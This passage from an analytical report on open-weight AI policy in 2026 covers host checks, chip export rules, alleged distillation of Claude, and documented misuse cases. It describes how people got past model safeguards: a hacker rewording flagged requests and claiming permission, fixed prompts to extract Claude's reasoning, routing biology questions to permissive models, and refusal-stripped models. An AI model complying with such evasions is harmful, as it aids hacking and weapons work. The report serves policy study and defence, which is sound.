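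A host can apply the same checks and limits to an open-weight model as a closed developer applies to its own. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to hosting services, identity systems and monitoring tools, where AI systems come into contact with the world. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise says the firms that provide access to models are often best positioned to deal with misuse. The Center publishes that blog, so both pieces reflect one institution's view. That view is sensible for hosted use, because a host sees suspicious requests, while a chip maker learns only who bought the chip.

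Any number of companies can host an open-weight model, so a customer banned by one host of GLM-5.2 can go to another, perhaps in another country, that checks less strictly. A customer banned from Claude doesn't have that option, because no other company can legitimately offer Claude without Anthropic's agreement. Because customers can switch hosts, checks on open-weight models work much better when most hosts apply similar rules. A host that checks more strictly than its competitors also loses honest customers, many of whom chose open weights because they didn't want anyone to read their data.

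The number of hosts is also likely to grow. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) advise smaller countries to secure their own capacity for running models, partly because the United States showed in June that it could cut off access to a closed model. They think countries that can't afford to train frontier models could still do this, and they recommend open-weight models as a hedge. A country that took this advice would be less vulnerable to US decisions. Its hosts would also answer to its own authorities, and American rules might not bind them.

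None of this affects people who run models on their own machines. But if every host checks its customers, an attacker has to pay for private hardware, which is the situation Lambert's estimate describes. An attacker who finds even a few hosts that don't check can pay by the token instead and avoid most of that cost.

### What chip controls can slow

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Only a few countries can make the chips and the machines that produce them. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. Since October 2022, the United States has used this position to limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy.

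These controls affect open weights because the leading open developers are now mostly Chinese. A developer with fewer chips trains its next model more slowly or makes it smaller, so the controls may lengthen the capability lag. They can also limit how many customers the developer serves at once, but they can't stop anyone from copying a model that is already public.

American policy on chip exports has not been consistent. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies, at least in the short term, make up for their shortage of computing power when training frontier models. A chip shortage also probably hinders post-training less than pretraining, and all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

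Chinese companies also rented computing power on advanced AI chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the most advanced American AI chips as Washington tightened export controls. Data centres there sold the chips' computing power to customers in China. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't state whether the restriction covered renting out the chips' computing power. One provider of rented computing power, Megaspeed International of Singapore, serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

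### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice on 15 November, saying it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It released the text on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. The threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS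 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026, lists the countries). The rule also covers indirect customers. If a data centre rents chips to a company in an unrestricted country, and that company trains or provides models for a Chinese one, the supplier may still need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

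Suppliers have to find out what checks a data centre makes on its customers' ownership. If the centre can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts using them to provide restricted customers with computing above the threshold needs authorisation, even if it had nothing to do with importing them. Operators already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule exempts computing used only by commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

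BIS also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Together these measures should make it considerably harder for a large Chinese developer to rent a training cluster abroad.

WilmerHale calls the 12-million threshold notably low, because the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is low for a company training frontier models but high for one that only runs them. If Moonshot's 64 accelerators were H100s, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to run eleven copies of Kimi K3 and stay below the threshold. It could instead rent enough for seven copies of the much larger model in Lambert's estimate. Either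 would be too little for a popular commercial service but ample for a team of hackers.

The customer checks concern ownership and location, so they do little to stop other kinds of misuse. A data centre could comply with the rule while renting 64 accelerators to a criminal in Europe who runs a model that doesn't refuse requests. The rule also does nothing about chips that Chinese companies run for themselves in China, or about privately owned gaming cards. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models do little about misuse inside the United States.

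The rule doesn't restrict model weights either. It removed ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control on closed weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that control would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS has shifted its focus from weights to hardware, which makes sense for models that anyone can download but leaves closed weights without a published control of their own. Commerce can still write to individual developers, as it did to Anthropic in June.

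The new controls may not last, because they depart from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data centre, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition existing data centres would break by carrying on without the new licence. A court might therefore narrow the rule, but cautious data-centre operators may turn Chinese customers away long before then.

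### Are there chokepoints left?

Two months before the rule appeared, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. He is right that other things needed to use the weights may still be controllable. How much this helps depends on whether attackers have to pass through chokepoints that a government can police.

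Advanced chips are fairly easy to control because few companies make them, the buyers of large clusters are easy to identify, and training a frontier model takes a great many chips. Controls on chips are therefore a good way to slow down a rival country's developers, but they work poorly against a criminal, who needs far fewer chips for a much shorter time and can rent them from a company that acquired them lawfully. A threshold low enough to catch that criminal would also require checks on thousands of universities, start-ups and hospitals.

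Hosts are better placed to catch misuse by individual customers, but export law is an awkward way to make them do it. Export controls depend on where an item goes and who receives it, while a host's most useful evidence is what the customer does. An American criminal using an American host, for example, is not a foreign recipient. Requiring hosts to verify customers and respond to signs of an attack would be more direct, and the requirement could cover customers of any nationality. Other countries would still need similar rules, because customers could otherwise choose a host elsewhere.

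Once a small model is published, there may be no way to control who runs it. Someone with a gaming card and a 27-billion-parameter model needs nothing else to run it, and restricting gaming cards in general would take an enormous effort against people who mostly use them for games. The case for export controls therefore weakens as dangerous capabilities move into smaller models.

A government can also act before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. In October 2026 China proposed adding large AI models to its list of export-controlled technologies. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft's thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 training operations and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

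China's Ministry of Commerce also began requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, while the list was still a draft. The requirement covers licensing a technology to someone abroad and transferring ownership or control of it, and the ministry can add other kinds of transfer later. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that exporting an AI model is less clearly defined than exporting a metal ingot, and posting weights online publicly is an especially difficult case. The ministry has said that foreigners' access through websites and APIs would remain outside the restrictions. If the final rules treat publication as an export, Moonshot could still offer K3's successor abroad as a hosted service but might need a licence to release its weights.

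## How restricted capabilities pass into open models through distillation

A developer short of chips can save computing through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a rival's closed model. The developer can gain some of that model's ability without having its weights. Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese laboratories have done this secretly and on a very large scale. If so, selling access to a closed model also helps open-weight developers catch up with it. But a rival can't collect answers that the host blocks, so restricting access might also slow imitators.

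### What a rival collects and trains

Distillation is usually legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The larger model, called the teacher, answers many prompts. The developer then fine-tunes the smaller model, called the student, on these prompts and answers until it responds similarly to new prompts. A rival can do the same with answers from a hosted model, although Anthropic's terms forbid this and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

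The teacher's reasoning is often more useful to a rival than its final answers, because it shows the student the steps that lead to them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A rival can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns partly by trial and error, so the teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit what the student can learn.

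Distillation mostly saves a rival work in post-training. It doesn't replace pretraining, so the rival still needs a capable model of its own to start from. According to US agencies, Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens of text, while O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion to train each of their small models.

A skill should carry over well if the teacher's answers show how to apply it and the rival can collect many varied examples. Programming meets both conditions, and Anthropic says the laboratories concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. Skills that rarely appear in the collected answers should carry over poorly. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the White House conceded in its April memo that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities.

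Refusals may not carry over either. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the memo accuses distillers of deliberately removing them. Distillers may not need to remove anything, because a student model trained only on helpful answers has no examples of refusals. The student's developer can still add refusals, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2.

### The allegations

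Anthropic and US officials made at least six public accusations between February and September 2026.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 23 April | White House science office | Unnamed entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
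| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, head of the science office | Moonshot | "Industrial-scale" copying of Fable |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Six companies, including Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | At least seven laboratories | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone |

In the April memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memo named no company (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios wrote on X that the campaigns used jailbreaking techniques and tens of thousands of proxies. OpenAI had already told members of Congress in February that it had evidence of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek.

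In a letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The Reuters report carried by Euronext says that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and that Anthropic said distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

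Anthropic's September report said that operators linked to Alibaba put a fixed instruction in every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). The 151 million exchanges took place between May and July, which overlaps with the period in the June letter, so the two totals can't be added.

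Kratsios's claim about Moonshot is harder to assess. According to Truth on the Market, he said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. But Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before the government's order, and it returned on 1 July, 15 days before Moonshot launched K3. Less than three weeks of access could probably have influenced only the last stage of K3's training, even if Moonshot moved as quickly as MiniMax, which Anthropic says redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Of the customer requests that Moonshot diverted to Claude, most went to the older Opus models, according to Anthropic's September figures.

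### Denials and independent evidence

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter. Responding to the accusation against Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements could be true if the ministry meant that companies distil their own models.

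Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic named SenseTime among the distillers in September. Anthropic isn't neutral either, because it competes with these companies and has asked Congress to penalise them. It is also fighting music publishers' claims that it copied lyrics to train Claude, which makes its complaint look awkward but has no bearing on whether Alibaba copied Claude.

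Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors. Outsiders can't check this without the logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the debate rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories and that the public record did not show how much any Chinese laboratory depended on distillation.

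In September the three agencies went further, writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the laboratories' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies' support makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, though some of their evidence may have come from the companies that made the accusations. It is weaker evidence of how much the campaigns mattered. The volume of traffic shows that the laboratories wanted Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved their models. Measuring that would require the laboratories' training records, or training the same model with and without the extracted answers. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such evidence.

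### Detecting the copying

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts.

The agencies' advisory recommends watching for accounts that use an unusual amount for what they pay, or that reach their maximum usage immediately, according to AFCEA. These checks would miss a campaign that spreads its requests across enough accounts. The June letter's figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. If Anthropic closed some accounts early, the others would have handled more. The September figures for Alibaba average about 470 a day per account,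 which should be much easier to notice.

Some of the traffic comes from real customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those users as Kimi's. Such requests are as varied as any other customer's, so a search for repetitive prompts would probably miss them.

A laboratory may not need its own accounts. Resellers of access to closed models record their customers' exchanges and sell them as training data, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from outside vendors, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports. But the buyer can't be sure the transcripts come from the advertised model. A reseller's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on medical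 questions in a test by the German research centre CISPA, compared with about 84 percent through Google's own service.

Developers could detect more distillation attempts by sharing information about them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do so. But Just Security reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. It suggests guidance like the 2014 statement in which American regulators reassured companies sharing information about cyberattacks.

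Stricter checks on new customers also inconvenience honest students and security researchers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts used these routes most.

### Hidden safeguards in Fable 5

A host can also make its answers less useful for training. At Fable 5's launch on 9 June, Anthropic told users when it sent a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8 instead, but not when it diverted a request because it suspected distillation. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its customers and hampering open research, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguards visible on 11 June.

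Anthropic had an obvious reason for secrecy, because a notice lets distillers discard the weaker answers and find out which prompts avoid the safeguards. Without one, they may train on Opus 4.8's answers believing they come from Fable 5. But an honest researcher testing Fable 5 with thousands of similar questions could also trigger the safeguard and unknowingly publish results for Opus 4.8.

The September advisory nonetheless recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This would have much the same drawback as Anthropic's hidden safeguard, and might be worse, because Opus 4.8 is at least meant to give a good answer. A customer flagged by mistake could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, and so have no reason to appeal. Visibly refusing to answer is less effective against distillers but much fairer to other customers.

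Truth on the Market also applies its argument for policing hosts to distillation, and adds that restricting open models instead would protect closed developers from the consequences of their own poor security. This is reasonable for accounts that a developer opens itself, but less so for transcripts sold by a reseller. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that the export controls in force did not cover unauthorised distillation, so export law was not an easy alternative. US officials have discussed sanctions, but they had not punished Chinese AI companies when Reuters' report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* appeared in The Straits Times.

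### Does gating starve imitators?

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers should learn less about subjects on which the teacher refuses to help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 did so much worse at writing exploits than its general benchmark scores would predict. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, while Anthropic's classifiers blocked the answers about advanced hacking. This explanation is the outlet's own inference, which it does not attribute to the British and American institutes that tested K3.

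If the suggestion is right, access gates would slow the spread of the skills they restrict, even if they were imperfect. An attacker may need only one successful jailbreak to get a working exploit, but a distiller needs a large and varied set of examples, so a safeguard that fails occasionally might still keep it from collecting enough.

Anthropic's account of Z.AI's behaviour offers some support. Infobae reports that Z.AI first targeted Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences harder to get past, and switched to Opus 4.6. If the account is accurate, a developer of open models wanted the restricted skill and turned to a weaker teacher model because of the safeguards.

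The evidence from K3 itself is weaker. The newest closed models had recently improved most at writing exploits, so any model a few months behind them would compare especially poorly on that task, whether or not its developer had used distillation. K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, not far below the 38 percent that CAISI had given Opus 4.8 with its system-level safeguards off. If Moonshot learned mainly from Opus models, as Anthropic's figures suggest, blocked answers could explain only a small gap. K3 was closer to the leading models on the simulated network attack, even though that test also involves hacking that a hosted Claude should refuse to help with.

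A better test would include several restricted subjects. Fable 5's safeguards also cover biology and chemistry, so a model distilled from it should be unusually weak in those subjects too. A developer could test the idea more directly by training two copies of a student model, one with the teacher's hacking answers and one without.

Restricting access to a frontier model can at most slow a laboratory that has other ways to develop the same capabilities. Exploit writing suits trial and error because a program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model on its own successful attempts without a teacher model. Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, wrote working exploits for Firefox. Z.AI may have gained some of this ability from Opus 4.6 and some from its own research, but the public evidence doesn't show how much came from each.

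Stealing a model's weights would bypass restrictions on access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case concerned trade secrets rather than a copy of a finished model, but a thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would also have the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

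Other Chinese laboratories also pick up extracted capabilities through published techniques and open-weight releases, according to an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. Once one open-weight model has a restricted skill, any developer can use an altered copy to train other models, so restricting access to the original model no longer keeps the skill from spreading.

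## What attackers and defenders have done with open-weight models

Open-weight models now have some of the hacking skills that closed developers restrict, but the harm depends on who uses the models and for what. The clearest evidence of harm so far comes from image generators, which people have used to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Evidence about hacking and weapons comes mostly from closed models, because their hosts can see what customers do. For defense, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

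### Working out what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. They based it on the threat modelling that computer security specialists use, and it has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
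2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could improve its defences in response.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The result of the fourth step depends on what the open model is compared with. If an open model explains something already on Wikipedia, it adds little compared with a web search. It may add a lot compared with a hosted model that reliably refuses to explain it, but not compared with one whose safeguards often fail. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

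The researchers applied the method to software that finds security flaws automatically and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this, and they expected models to improve defenders' tools as well.

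That judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. The first assumption failed for a time in 2026, when the Commerce Department's order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. The judgement also applied only to finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that malware would need its own analysis, and presumably so would working exploits like those GLM-5.3 produced for Firefox.

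They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had left steps out. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. Researchers disagreed partly because they were answering different parts of the question. The method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and it can't assess kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

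### NTIA's conclusion two years on

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, applied the same idea to American policy. President Biden ordered a report on open weights in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), defines marginal risks as those unique to open-weight models "relative to risks from other existing technologies", including closed models.

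NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track the capability lag, and stay ready to act, including by restricting certain classes of weights. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

NTIA's advice against restrictions therefore doesn't settle what to do about the models of 2026. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, which is much stronger evidence of dangerous capability than NTIA had. But NTIA asked about marginal risk, and a test score doesn't measure how much extra harm people have done with a model. The evidence on marginal risk is still limited, so NTIA's refusal to decide is easier to defend than its advice about the models of 2024.

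NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Developers could not withdraw open weights they had already released.

### Attackers who run their own models

For sexual images, unlike bug-finding, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, and they pointed to several real incidents. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators made this much easier for people with no special skill. Somebody can fine-tune a generator on pictures of a particular person and share the altered version, which others can then run on a laptop or even a phone.

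A hosted image generator would often have been a poor substitute, because its developer can block such requests. Existing open generators will stay in circulation whatever developers do next, but websites can still limit the harm by removing the images and the generators tuned to make them.

The evidence about language models is less direct. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes two weapons projects in which users ran models themselves. In one, a researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to another model, which they ran on an internal network.

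Anthropic doesn't name that model or explain what it contributed, so it may not have been open-weight. Claude did the programming that Anthropic describes. But a hosted American model would have been a poor fit for the finished software, since a military user would have good reason not to send target data to a foreign company.

Anthropic believes a small freelance team in Russia designed the other project, a swarm of attack drones. Claude wrote and tested much of the code. Each drone was to carry a small language model that would control whether it attacked, observed or returned to base. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no use in combat. A hosted model could hardly have filled this role, because a drone may lose its connection near the front. Anthropic doesn't identify the small model either, but a freelance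 team is more likely to have adapted a published model than to have trained its own.

### Hackers who used hosted models

There is much more evidence about hacking with closed models than with open-weight ones. Anthropic describes a spying operation, apparently by a Russian state group, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. In another case, a single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

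All the hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This could mean the restrictions on those models worked, or that the older models were good enough. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The AI mainly did work that would previously have taken a team, and did it faster.

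An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 could probably have done much of this by the summer of 2026, though perhaps not the longest attacks. But many of these attackers had a cheap alternative to running their own model. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so somebody else paid for the computing and the activity appeared under the customers' names.

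Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes another lone hacker, who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research reconstructed the attacks from his files. He often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission.

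Uren thinks this hacker could now do equally well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible for routine break-ins, but Uren cites no test in which Qwen repeated the attacks. The case also shows that a hacker may have little reason to switch. If a hosted model hardly ever refuses, a local model without refusals would give him privacy and perhaps a lower price, but not much more help.

### Biological research on Claude

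Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its product for biological weapons development. The five cases it describes all involve scientists who got around its geographical restrictions. It withholds their names and countries, and doesn't claim they intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can also help people develop vaccines, but this project was planned for a military research institute. The request had come through a platform that secretly gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude and other models.

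Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those models were open-weight. That hardly matters for access restrictions, because although Claude's refusals reduced what the scientists got from Claude, the platform let them ask other models.

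In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu viruses to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers limited this work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data. A good open-weight model could probably have provided this kind of help by then. In the third case, a customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

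The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, some of which have medical uses. The classifiers mostly allowed this work too, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic now argues that no classifier can reliably identify a user's purpose in such research, and that developers should offer help with advanced biology only to users they have vetted.

These cases are weak evidence of weapons work, and Anthropic says they don't show an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude will go to some trouble to use it. If open-weight models had served their purposes equally well, some would presumably have used those instead. Others may have done so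 without Anthropic seeing it.

### Why known cases undercount private use

The number of known cases depends on how many people misuse a model and how likely they are to be noticed. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 run their own. If investigators identify half of the first group but only one in 50 of the second, the public record will contain 50 cases involving hosted models and two involving models the attackers ran themselves, even though both methods were equally common.

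A company that hosts a model can detect misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations and banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can compile a similar list of people who misuse GLM-5.2 on private machines. Companies that host open-weight models could publish what they find, but their figures would leave out anyone who runs the models privately.

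The victim of an attack may be unable to tell what kind of model the attacker used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know whether the attacker in the July break-in had used a hosted model or an open-weight one, even though it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It learned the answer from OpenAI, whose security team had noticed unusual activity by its own models. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have been able to recognise that its model was involved.

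Private misuse sometimes comes to light in other ways. OALABS identified Uren's hacker because he had left his working files and a résumé with his full name on a compromised server. The same mistake could expose a hacker who used an open-weight model. Anthropic learned about the two private models in the weapons projects because their users also used Claude. Sexual images become visible when people share them, which may partly explain why they are so much better documented than other misuse of open weights. If someone asks a private model how to plan an attack, the police may find no trace of it unless they seize the computer.

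We therefore can't tell from the small number of known cases whether private misuse is rare or common. Hosted models are easier to use and often more capable, and attackers have found ways to get them cheaply, so many may not bother with open-weight models. Examining more seized computers and attackers' servers would help settle the question, especially if investigators routinely recorded which models they found.

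### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Researchers can avoid the detection problem by testing the models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, did this in a 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It listed 152 ways in which terrorists might misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The models ranged from small ones with 7 billion parameters to large flagships.

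Each test was one written request and one answer. The testers did not use jailbreaks or ask again after a refusal. They worded requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or with a claim to be doing research. They graded nearly 2,500 answers. To judge whether an answer gave real help, they compared it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

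About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a search would provide. The models refused 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of the time, they warned that the request was harmful but answered anyway, so counting warnings would have made them look safer than they were. When the testers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research and left the rest of the request alone, the share of requests the models complied with rose from 17 to 42 percent.

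The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained them to refuse mainly the most obviously dangerous requests.

Whether a model was open or closed did not explain the results. The two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, followed closely by a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. But the pilot also included two models that other people had altered to remove their refusals, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Falcon3's score is therefore reassuring about people who use it as released, but much less reassuring about anyone willing to look for an altered copy.

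Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound, because a persistent user would get more out of the models than its testers did with a single question. That is fair as a claim about how willing the models are to help, but not about how much terrorism would result. No one in the pilot tried to carry out a plan, and a person with good instructions may still lack the materials, skill or resolve. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities, so an altered model that answers everything may answer badly. The comparison between types of model is rough, because the pilot included only two altered models and four closed ones.

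By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate open-weight models from hosted ones, and they can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Arrests and prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct, so the count is weak evidence about the newest models.

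Terrorists have tended to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Sceptics therefore expect little change from AI, while Tech Against Terrorism argues that a model without refusals, running on a private computer, fits that description almost perfectly. This is true of small models, but the largest ones need a lot of expensive hardware, so a terrorist will usually have to choose between privacy and the best available help.

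### How Hugging Face investigated the July break-in

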